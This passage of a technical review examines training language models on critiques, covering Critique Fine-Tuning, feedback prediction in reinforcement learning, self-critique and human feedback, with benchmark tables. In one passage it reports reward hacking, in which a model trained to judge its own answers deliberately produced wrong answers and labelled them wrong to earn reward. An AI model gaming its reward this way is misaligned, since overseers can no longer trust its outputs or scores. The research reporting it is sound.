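If this is right, critiques have an advantage partly because training on them harms the model less. A better imitation baseline would train the model on its own solutions that reach the correct final answer, since these are already in its style. Luo and colleagues got a modest improvement from such training. Wang, Yue and Chen did not include this baseline, so their experiments show only that training on critiques works better than training on another model's solutions. That result is narrower than their subtitle, "Learning to Critique is More Effective than Learning to Imitate".

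### Critiques of a single problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, reduced the 50,000 questions to one. In their main problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. Ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models critiqued every solution. The researchers removed critiques with evident mistakes or extreme length, then trained on 600 critiques.

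For comparison, they trained other copies on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven teachers, and on DeepScaleR, a dataset of 40,900 problems with solutions. The results for reinforcement learning on one problem come from an earlier study. The averages cover six benchmarks, with AIME 2025 in place of GSM8K.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Solutions, one problem | Solutions, 40,900 problems | Reinforcement learning, one problem | Critiques, one problem |
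|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | not given | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |

The evaluation was more careful than in the 50,000-question study. The researchers chose checkpoints using 500 problems that are not in MATH-500, and averaged AIME and AMC scores over 32 attempts. They also report higher baselines from another group's standardised evaluation, which put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 32.2 instead of 27.3. Using that baseline reduces the gain from critiques from 14.9 points to 10.0.

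The gain also depends on the problem. Critiques of three other problems gave averages of 36.3, 37.9 and 38.7, so the headline figure of 42.2 is the best of four. A developer who picked one of the four at random should expect about 39. Training on all four together gave 40.1, so adding problems did not reliably help. More varied solutions seemed to help, since the average was 37.6 or 38.7, depending on the model, when all 100 solutions came from one model.

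Training on critiques of one problem worked almost as well as training on critiques of 50,000 questions. On the five benchmarks that the two studies share, the model trained on 50,000 questions averages 50.2 and the model trained on the sail problem averages 47.7. The gap is about 2.5 points, though the evaluations differ slightly.

A problem about a sail can't teach a model competition geometry, so the critiques must have brought out abilities the model already had, perhaps by leading it to work more carefully, check its steps or state its final answer in the expected form. Results on logic puzzles fit this explanation. Training on critiques of one time-arithmetic problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a test about ambiguous pronouns from 5.0 to 28.3 per cent, while critiques of a problem from the pronoun test itself raised it only to 24.2 per cent.

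The critiques may not need to be correct. Wang, Nie and colleagues print an example training record in which the solution gives 12 as the cube root of 2,048. The true value is about 12.7, since 12³ is 1,728. The teacher model approved every step, then checked the answer by miscalculating 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, when it is 27. A few such mistakes evidently did not prevent the improvement.

This makes the method attractive for getting more out of a base model with little compute. It took 5 GPU hours, compared with more than 120 for reinforcement learning on one problem. But Wang, Nie and colleagues had mixed results with models that were already strong at reasoning. This would be expected if critiques mainly bring out unused ability, since such models have less of it left.

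### The doubt about Qwen

Most of the large gains come from Qwen models, whose mathematics scores can rise even with rewards that do not favour correct answers. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with reinforcement learning on what they called spurious rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that the models improved substantially when the rewards were random, depended only on the answer's format or favoured wrong answers.

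*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model, may strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen's habits include solving problems in the style of computer code, which often works. Alternatively, the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged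 possible contamination because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Qwen is not the only model affected. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, so the training contained no real problems to memorise. When the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The paper found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

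Given these results, a large gain over an untrained model is weak evidence for a particular training method. If random rewards can add 21 points to a MATH-500 score, a similar rise after critique training doesn't show that the critiques taught the model anything. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released. On that test, training on critiques of one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from a standardised baseline of 8.7 per cent to 14.6. This is better than the 7.1 from full-scale imitation and the 10.8 from reinforcement learning, but on 30 questions the 5.9-point gain is less than two extra correct answers. On AIME 2024, the trained model's 18.8 was slightly below the standardised baseline of 20.7.

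The comparison between critiques and solutions is less vulnerable to memorised problems, because both methods start from the same model and are tested on the same benchmarks. Memorisation would favour critiques only if imitation suppressed more of what the model remembered. That is possible, given how much SFT seems to disturb these models, and the benchmarks would then partly measure how little each method changes the original model.

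One control suggests that the content of the critiques matters as well. Critiques by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini should disturb the model about equally, but GPT-4o's gave results 5.1 points higher. A stronger test would pair each solution with a critique of a different one, as Chen and colleagues did when they checked whether critiques helped to repair programs. If Qwen improved just as much with mismatched critiques, the content of the critiques could not be the cause. Neither study of Critique Fine-Tuning includes this test.

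### Evidence from other models

Critique training also beat imitation on models outside the Qwen family, but by smaller margins. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 3.5 points higher with critique training than with imitation, and half of that difference came from MATH. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 21.7 after training on critiques and 16.5 after training on 40,900 solutions, but the critique-trained model was only 4.2 points better than the untrained one.

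An earlier study, *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023), provides better-controlled evidence on the LLaMA family. The researchers collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the faulty step, explain the mistake and finish the solution correctly. For example, one solution left out the first of three jars when adding up marbles, and GPT-4 pointed to the step, named the missing jar and gave the right total. The researchers kept only corrections that ended in the right answer and mixed them with ordinary solutions. For GSM8K, they used 12,523 corrections and 32,421 solutions.

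Training on the mixture improved all five models on all five tests, by 0.3 to 4.6 points over training on ordinary solutions alone. The most useful control turned each correction into an ordinary solution by removing the criticism and keeping the corrected reasoning, so both training sets covered the same questions and came from the same teacher. Training with the criticism still gave better results on GSM8K for every model except the smallest LLaMA-2 model. This is close to the test that LaFFi lacked, and it suggests that training on a discussion of the mistake helps more than training on the correct answer alone.

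The effect is small, however. When An and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training tokens, LLaMA-2-70B scored 83.5 per cent on GSM8K with the mixture and 82.1 with imitation alone. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 65.7 and 64.2. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error on each score is between 1.0 and 1.3 points. They also tested 20 checkpoints from each run on the test questions and reported the best, which inflates both methods' scores and adds noise to the comparison. The consistency of the gains across models is more persuasive than the size of any one gain.

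Removing either the explanation or the corrected solution from the records made the results clearly worse, while removing the note on which step was wrong had little effect. An and colleagues also found that, with large numbers of corrections, adding more kept improving the results of full fine-tuning but hardly improved those of low-rank training. A much larger version of LaFFi might therefore need full fine-tuning.

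Adding critiques to ordinary solutions helped LLaMA-2-70B, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B seemed to do better on critiques alone than on a mix of the two. The models' starting points may explain this. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA scored 56.8 per cent on GSM8K and Qwen scored 91.6 per cent, so LLaMA still had much to learn from worked solutions. A model that can't yet solve the problems probably needs demonstrations, with critiques as a supplement.

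Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write and critique summaries, using 6,235 summaries and 15,277 critiques, the largest early collection of human critiques. They wanted to help people judge the summaries, and people who saw the models' critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. They do not report whether learning to critique improved the models' summaries, although they could have used this collection to find out. For artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetising words, they trained one model on 100,000 answers, then added critiques and verdicts to the data for a second model. Comparing the two models' accuracy would have been a simple way to test whether learning to critique improved the answers.

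Recent work has extended the method to agents, which act over many steps. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports that written critiques teach an agent more than corrected actions alone, with no critic at test time. Privileged information about the task helped the critic most, and detailed prompting helped less. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) uses a version of Critique Fine-Tuning as a baseline for coding. This version deals with two weaknesses of the original. The critic sees whether each attempt succeeded, so it is less likely to approve a failed one, and the student keeps producing new attempts as it learns, so the critiques address its current mistakes.

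The clearest failure is Luo and colleagues' experiment, in which training on short overall judgments made Qwen2.5-7B much worse at mathematics. Wang, Yue and Chen improved the same model with more detailed critiques. GPT-4o often recalculated the steps in its critiques, and the teachers in the one-problem study were told to supply a correct solution whenever the student's was wrong. Such critiques partly demonstrate how to solve the problem, so some of the apparent advantage of criticism over imitation may come from imitating a teacher who is checking someone's work.

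## Adding feedback prediction to reinforcement learning

LaFFi and Critique Fine-Tuning train a model only on critiques, so it gets no practice at answering. Song and colleagues instead add feedback prediction to reinforcement learning. The model answers questions and earns rewards as usual, and the same update trains it to predict critiques of its answers. The doubts about Qwen and memorised benchmarks are weaker here because the model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a program generated the puzzles in three of the tests.

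### Critiques that are missing at test time

During training, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, provides the feedback. It is given the question and the learner's answer, but not the correct answer, and writes a critique of up to 200 words that ends with a verdict. The learner then answers again with the critique in its prompt. At test time there is no critique, and only the first answer counts.

Multi-turn reinforcement learning uses such data by maximising r + r′, the sum of the rewards for the first answer and the revision. After this training, 83.6 per cent of revisions were correct on Shortest Path, a puzzle about finding a route through a small grid. Only 38.4 per cent of first answers were correct, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers (38.5). The model had learned to use critiques, which doesn't help users who don't give any.

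The way the rewards add up may be partly responsible. In most of the experiments, the exchange stops once an answer is right. Suppose the model attempts the Beyoncé question eight times, and the two rewards count equally. Each weight below applies to the first answer in an attempt and equals that attempt's total reward minus the average across all eight.

| First answer | Revision | Attempts | Total reward | Weight, multi-turn | Weight, single answers only |
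|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes | Not needed | 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Billboard | Forbes | 4 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Billboard | Billboard | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Multi-turn training reinforces "Billboard" as strongly as "Forbes" whenever the revision succeeds. Over all six wrong attempts, the weights on "Billboard" add up to −0.5, compared with −1.5 when only single answers count. Discounting the second reward would restore part of the difference.

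### The joint objective

Feedback prediction adds one term. Training maximises the average of

r + r′ − λ × [−log P(c | x, y)],

where λ is 0.2. The term in brackets is LaFFi's loss.

One update on the Beyoncé question has four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers, and the provider critiques them.
2. The model revises the wrong answers with the critiques in its prompt.
3. The rewards give each first answer and each revision a weight, and the update makes them more or less probable accordingly.
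4. A separate prompt presents the question and "Billboard" and asks for feedback. The update raises the probability of "Incorrect. The passage attributes the report to Forbes", at a fifth of the full strength.

A real update covers 32 questions with eight first answers each, or 256 in total. If all eight answers to a question and all their revisions are wrong, the gradient for that question comes entirely from the critiques. This must have been common early in training. The untrained model solved 5.8 per cent of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, which ask who is lying. If every puzzle were equally hard, 62 per cent of the groups of eight would contain no correct first answer. On Binary Matrix, which asks for each cell's distance to the nearest 0 in a small grid, the model solved 0.1 per cent, and the same calculation gives 99 per cent of groups with no correct first answer.

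### First-answer scores

The table gives scores for first answers, without any critique. The first seven rows are percentages, and the last two are ratings from 1 to 10. The names in brackets are the training sets.

| Test | Untrained | Single answers | Multi-turn | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
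| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Multi-turn training is the right baseline for feedback prediction, since the only difference is the added loss. Adding feedback prediction improves accuracy by more than 50 points on both Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, which is far too much to be chance, even with only 200 test puzzles. On Binary Matrix the gain is 2.8 points, or about six puzzles, because multi-turn training had already solved the task. Binary Matrix is also an exception to the rule that multi-turn training neglects the first answer. Correct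 single answers were extremely rare on this task, and successful revisions probably gave the model something to learn from.

In mathematics the gains are 4.4 and 5.8 points on MATH500. On AIME the differences amount to fewer than two correct answers.

The LitBench result needs more caution because a language model scored the stories, and training may partly have taught the learner what such judges score highly. Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, reached 8.25, close to feedback prediction's 8.40. On WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing and uses a different judge, Feedback Descent scored below the untrained model, and feedback prediction beat multi-turn training by only 0.10.

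Song and colleagues report that critiques helped on Shortest Path, where the model got stuck replying "infeasible" to every grid under ordinary reinforcement learning. In one example, the critique pointed out a legal move the model had overlooked, then listed every cell on the way to the destination.

The critique in that example contained the solution, and a critique of a mathematics problem in the same paper contained the correct total. Multi-turn training uses this text only as input, but feedback prediction trains the learner to write it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a stronger model's solutions, as with Critique Fine-Tuning. Fine-tuning on Qwen3-235B's own solutions to the same problems would have been a useful baseline.

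### Self-distillation

The rival method in the table trains the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt. The model writes a revision y′ with the critique in its prompt, and the update changes the probability of y′ given the question alone. Each revision's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. In the Beyoncé example that average is 2/8, so each revision to "Forbes" has a weight of +0.75 and each failed revision has a weight of −0.25.

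Training subtracts the average reward of the first answers as a baseline, so the weights shrink to zero only as those answers become reliable. If it subtracted the revisions' average instead, every weight would be zero whenever all the revisions were right, and the model would learn nothing from them. With a 95 per cent success rate and eight revisions, that would happen 66 per cent of the time.

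The model wrote the revisions after seeing a critique, and would have written them with different probabilities without one. The standard correction for this mismatch multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities. Over a whole AIME solution, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142, which makes the correction useless in practice. Song and colleagues dropped the correction and accepted some bias, which made training more stable and more accurate.

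Feedback prediction did better on all three puzzles and on MATH500, while self-distillation did better on both writing tests. The paper attributes self-distillation's success in writing to a smaller difference between the model's answers with and without a critique. It also suggests that critiques are easier to predict in mathematics because they are "more subjective" there, but "subjective" is probably a slip for "objective". Mathematical critiques should be more predictable because a solution either contains an error or doesn't, while two good critics of a short story may write entirely different things.

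*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* gets a similar signal without sampling a revision. The model recomputes the token probabilities for its original attempt with the feedback in the prompt, and training moves its probabilities without feedback towards these. Suppose the critique lowers the probability of "Billboard" from 0.60 to 0.05 and raises that of "Forbes" from 0.30 to 0.90. Each token's weight in the update is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, −2.48 for "Billboard" and +1.10 for "Forbes", so the update makes "Forbes" more likely even if no attempt produced it. With error messages as feedback, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 per cent on a set of recent programming problems, compared with 41.2 for GRPO. The method depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback, and the gains were larger for larger models.

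Revisions can also draw on several failures at once. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts all the failed attempts at a question into one prompt with their critiques. When few first answers succeed, a successful revision replaces one of the failures in the training group. With the same learner and feedback provider as in Song and colleagues' experiments, this method averaged 50.2 on open-ended tasks, compared with 40.9 for a method that used critiques alone. Nearly half of that 9.3-point lead comes from one of the six scores, and the lead shrank to 2.3 points with Qwen-3-8B as the learner.

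### The missing verdict-only test

To test whether the critiques' content mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse with these verdicts than with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Multi-turn training also did worse, except on first answers in Knights and Knaves, where performance barely changed.

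They did not run this test on feedback prediction, where it would be most informative. If predicting "incorrect" had produced most of the improvement, the hints and explanations would be unnecessary. Weston's results make that unlikely, since predicting verdicts taught his network little when nearly all the answers were wrong. But his network was tiny and, in that comparison, was trained without rewards. The representation-learning theory doesn't resolve the question either, since it doesn't require the feedback to be relevant.

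### Mixing critique tasks into reinforcement learning

Some evidence on verdicts comes from a related method, in which the model reasons about a given answer, gives a verdict and is rewarded if it is right. Nobody has to write critiques, because a program can check the verdicts.

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turned part of a programming dataset into critique tasks. Another model wrote a program for each problem, and the correct verdict was "true" if the program passed more than 80 per cent of the tests. They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the share of critique tasks. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, which averaged 44.8 before training. The last column leaves out LiveCodeBench because the researchers used it to select checkpoints.

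| Share of critique tasks | Average on five scores | Average without LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.7 | 43.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| 100% | 44.5 | 41.4 |

The best share was 20 per cent, but the lead over 50 per cent is only half a point without LiveCodeBench, and there were no runs at 10 or 30 per cent. The safer conclusion is that some critique tasks help and that replacing all the ordinary tasks hurts. With critique tasks alone, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. The 20 per cent mixture also scored 52.8 on four kinds of logic puzzle, compared with 48.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning, although all the training was on programming. (The figure of 20 per cent is not comparable to Song and colleagues' λ of 0.2, which is the weight of a loss that applies to critiques of the model's answers throughout training.)

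In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own answers to mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the models briefly on 1,339 critiques from GPT-5. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Judging only | Answering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
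| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 |

Training only on judging improved the model's answers, but much less than training on answering did. Chen, Wang and colleagues found instead that models trained to judge did about as well at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Training on both judging and answering scored 2.2 to 2.8 points higher than training on answering alone. The combined training used the same questions but needed more computation, because the model also had to write critiques, and the model learned more slowly.

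Most of the benefit depended on balancing right and wrong answers. The researchers stored one of each per question for the model to judge. When they sampled answers at random instead, most were wrong, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.3, only 0.6 points above answering alone.

When the model was trained only to judge its own newly generated answers, it began to produce wrong answers and label them all as wrong, which earned high rewards. Yang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Training the model to judge a fixed set of answers prepared in advance prevented this, as did training it on both answering and judging.

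These gains of two or three points are much smaller than those from feedback prediction on puzzles, but not much smaller than those in mathematics. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that correct verdicts have some value when the model reaches them by reasoning. In code generation, *ExecuCritic* (2026) separates the roles further by training a coder and a critic together as two agents. The critic ranks programs before they run and gives feedback when all of them fail.

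### Self-critique at test time

A model that can predict critiques can also critique its own answers when no feedback provider is available. Song and colleagues had their model answer, critique the answer, and answer again with that critique in the prompt, for up to five rounds. Accuracy rose on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, then levelled off after a few rounds. They also rewarded the model for self-critiques that led to correct revisions. In mathematics, this reward alone made little difference, but combining it with the feedback-prediction loss clearly improved results.

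Wang and colleagues found no such benefit for Critique Fine-Tuning. In their two-stage procedure, the model solved a problem, judged its solution and started again if it judged the solution incorrect, up to eight times. In the single-pass version, the model did all of this in one response. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

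| Temperature | MATH: direct | MATH: single-pass | MATH: two-stage | Minerva-Math: direct | Minerva-Math: single-pass | Minerva-Math: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | – | – | 42.3 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| 0.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 37.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 0.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.6 |

Self-critique lowered scores less than this comparison suggests, because repeated attempts need some randomness, which lowered scores on its own. At the same temperature, the two-stage procedure usually scored only one or two points below answering directly, and on Minerva-Math at temperature 0.6 it scored slightly higher.

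The most important difference between the two experiments may be the retry prompt. In Wang and colleagues' two-stage procedure, the new attempt starts from the question alone, so a detailed explanation of an error has no more effect than the word "incorrect". In Song and colleagues' procedure, the prompt includes the critique. Their model was also trained extensively to revise and learned from critiques of its own answers, while the Critique Fine-Tuning model was never trained to revise and learned mostly from critiques of other models' work.

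The model's starting accuracy also matters. Suppose a model solves 79 of 100 problems, then wrongly rejects 8 of its correct solutions and rightly rejects 8 of its 21 wrong ones. If it retries those 16 problems and solves 7 of the 8 it had right but only 1 of the 8 it had wrong, it still has 79 right. A weaker model has more mistakes to find. Song and colleagues' model started at 56.7 per cent on MATH500.

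Other work confirms that new errors can easily cancel out corrections. On the scientific problems in *ReCrit* (2026), the untrained model corrected 2.78 per cent of answers when it reviewed them, but changed 2.68 per cent from right to wrong. Rewarding only the final answer raised the net gain from 0.11 to 0.17 points, and rewards that depended on how the answer had changed worked better. Ruan and colleagues had their model write ten programs for each problem, used the same model to critique each program 64 times, and chose the program with the most favourable verdicts. This did not improve accuracy, even though training on critique tasks had made the model better at programming. Huang and colleagues observed that ordinary reinforcement learning can make later self-refinement worse, so they train answering and refinement together.

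Critics do better when their training depends on whether the revision succeeds. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first trains a critic on good critiques of programs, then rewards it when a revised program passes the tests. Although the critic was trained on single revisions, its critiques also helped over several rounds. The comparison most relevant to compute is in *Critique-RL* (2025), where one answer, critiqued by a separately trained critic and then revised, was more accurate than a majority vote over twelve answers from a model trained directly with reinforcement learning.

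## Deciding how much of the feedback people should write

Language models wrote nearly all the critiques in the experiments on mathematics and puzzles. Their critiques are cheap, but they miss errors and don't always reflect what users want. LaFFi varied how much of the feedback came from people and found that more human feedback gave better results. Whether more human feedback is still worth paying for depends on how good the model critic is and what else the money could buy.

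### LaFFi's tests of share and quantity

In LaFFi, a model critic drafted the feedback on each of the 932 answers, and annotators corrected or approved the drafts. Li and colleagues used the two versions to make five training sets of 932 critiques each for their 7-billion-parameter model, varying the share of annotators' versions from 0 to 100 per cent. In a second test, they used only the annotators' versions and varied the number of critiques.

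| Training set | Human critiques | Model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 0% human | 0 | 932 |
| 20% human | 186 | 746 |
| 50% human | 466 | 466 |
| 80% human | 746 | 186 |
| 100% human | 932 | 0 |
| Human only, small | 200 | 0 |
| Human only, medium | 400 | 0 |

F1 and precision tended to rise with the share of critiques written by people, but when that share was below 50 per cent, accuracy was lower than with no fine-tuning. As with plain SFT, F1 probably rose partly because the model abstained less often. The rise in precision is better evidence that the human critiques helped, because attempting more questions does not in itself make a larger share of the answers correct.

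F1 also rose as the human-only set grew from 200 to 400 to 932 critiques. The model trained on 200 still often replied that the answer could not be found.

The first test can't show whether the model critiques were harmful or just less useful. Going from 20 to 50 per cent adds 280 human critiques and removes 280 model ones, and either change could have caused the improvement. Comparing results across the two tests avoids this problem. The 20 per cent mixture has 186 human critiques, almost as many as the small human-only set, so a large difference between their results would mostly come from the 746 model critiques. The 50 per cent mixture and the medium set can be compared in the same way, since they have 466 and 400 human critiques.

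Li and colleagues do not discuss either pair, but they report that the 20 per cent mixture was less accurate than the untrained model, and that the model trained on 200 human critiques alone kept much of its tendency to abstain. Adding the 746 model critiques therefore probably made the model attempt more questions. That would lower its accuracy whether or not its reading had improved, so F1 is the measure to compare.

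The mixtures may also have been at a disadvantage because they covered fewer questions, regardless of who wrote the critiques. Li and colleagues sampled the human and model critiques at random from two sets that covered the same 932 questions. If the two samples were independent, about 233 questions appeared twice in the 50 per cent mixture and another 233 did not appear, so the model saw only about 699 different questions.

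Many records may also have been identical in the all-human and all-model sets. If annotators approved 40 per cent of the drafts unchanged, the two sets would differ in only 559 records, and the whole improvement would come from those. LLaMA 7B was a weak critic. A better one would leave annotators less to correct, as the good results with GPT-4o-mini's critiques in mathematics suggest. The 50 per cent threshold is therefore not a general rule, and it rests on single training runs.

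### Ten thousand replies from crowd workers

In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) repeated Weston's film experiment with feedback from people instead of templates. They first trained a memory network on the known answers to 1,000 questions written by crowd workers. The network then answered 10,000 more questions, and workers replied to its answers as a teacher would.

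The workers could see the correct answers. The researchers asked them to vary their wording and warned that copied replies would be rejected. When the network answered "fantasy" to a question about who wrote the story of *Coraline*, a worker pointed out that this was a genre and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman. In another reply, the worker wrote only that there were many options and the network's answer was not among them.

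The table shows the percentage of about 8,000 test questions that the network answered correctly. The columns give the share of the 10,000 new answers that could earn a reward by being correct. Every row except feedback prediction alone also uses the original 1,000 correct answers.

| Training | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded answers only | 33.3 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Feedback prediction only, human replies | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
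| Both, human replies | 43.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| Both, template verdicts | 38.2 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 40.8 |
| Both, half verdicts and half answers | 45.9 | 46.5 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Both, templates that name the answer | 47.3 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 |

The combination with human replies scored 43.1 per cent without any rewards for the new answers. Adding rewards raised the score by about one point at most, and each score has a standard error of 0.6 points. The large gain over feedback prediction alone came from mixing in the 1,000 correct answers.

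Li, Miller and colleagues also trained the network on correct answers alone. It scored 33.3 per cent with 1,000 answers, 42.9 with 5,000 and 47.6 with 10,000. The 10,000 human replies therefore raised the score about as much as 4,000 extra correct answers would have. Since the workers had the correct answers in front of them, the researchers could have got better results by training on those answers. The experiment shows that feedback prediction works with the untidy language of real people, but not that writing replies was a good use of the workers' time.

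Human replies did better than template verdicts, but a program that named the correct answer after every mistake did 4 to 5 points better than human replies, so the content of the feedback mattered more than who wrote it. The variety of human language probably lowered this small network's score by several points, and a pretrained language model should handle that variety much better.

When the correct answers are known, a program can write two of the three parts of a LaFFi critique at almost no cost, such as "The correct answer is Forbes. The predicted answer is incorrect." Only the third part, the reason, needs a person or a capable model, so annotators should spend their time on it.

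More feedback also had diminishing returns. With the mixture of template verdicts and answers, the first 10,000 replies and their rewards raised accuracy from 33.3 to 47.8 per cent. A second 10,000, on the improved network's answers, raised accuracy to between 49.3 and 50.4 per cent.

Buying feedback on a random sample of answers becomes wasteful as a model improves, because most of the replies are praise. It can even make the model less accurate. In simulations with bAbI's short stories, Li, Miller and colleagues repeatedly retrained a network on feedback about its latest answers. Once the network answered almost everything correctly, it received too little criticism and began predicting the same replies every time. Its accuracy over six rounds was 99, 96, 100, 30, 100 and 29 per cent. Balancing the types of reply kept accuracy at 97 per cent or above.

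### Feedback from chat partners

Paid annotators see the correct answer and have time to think, while users in the middle of a conversation don't, but only the users know what they wanted from the conversation. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, collected feedback from crowd workers who were chatting with a bot. When a classifier detected dissatisfaction in a worker's message, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. The researchers then trained the bot to predict the worker's answer, alongside its usual training on conversations between people.

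The input stops before the bot's bad response, so this is not quite feedback prediction as defined here. The feedback was also close to ordinary training data. In a sample of 200 messages, 53 per cent were lines the bot could have used word for word, and another 24.5 per cent contained such a line. Most of the rest were instructions, such as to answer the question about having children.

The test was to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. Each figure is the average accuracy of 20 training runs, which makes small differences more reliable than in LaFFi.

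| Feedback messages | With 20,000 ordinary examples | With 131,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 20,000 | 35.0% | 45.4% |
| 40,000 | 36.7% | 45.7% |
| 60,000 | 37.8% | 45.8% |

Increasing the ordinary examples from 20,000 to 40,000 raised accuracy by 5.9 points, to 36.2 per cent. Adding 20,000 feedback messages instead raised it by 4.7 points. The researchers did not clean these messages, some of which came from workers who had misunderstood the task. With 131,000 ordinary examples, even 60,000 feedback messages added only 1.1 points, so feedback helped most when other data were scarce.

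Hancock and colleagues also tested whether feedback should address a model's current mistakes. They retrained one bot after the first 20,000 messages, then collected the next 20,000 on its new mistakes. This bot scored 0.4 points higher than one trained on 40,000 messages from a single round. The benefit is small, so collecting feedback in two or three rounds makes sense if retraining is easy, but many rounds would probably not be worth the trouble.

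Choosing when to ask for feedback made more difference. A classifier trained on 1,000 satisfaction ratings detected dissatisfied conversation partners with an F1 of 0.84. Using the bot's uncertainty about what to say as the signal gave an F1 of only 0.56, because the bot is often uncertain when several replies would be fine.

### Making a few human critiques go further

Recent work uses human critiques to train a judge, which then supervises the main model or evaluates answers that no person has read. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains judges to read two answers, critique both and choose the better one. The usual training rewards only the right choice, which a judge can guess half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was still flawed in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for one 7-billion-parameter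 judge.

Their remedy gives the judge a bonus when it chooses correctly and its critique shares enough main points with a human critique. For pairs of answers without a human critique, a second network predicts the bonus. This network keeps training on the pairs with human critiques as the judge's writing changes.

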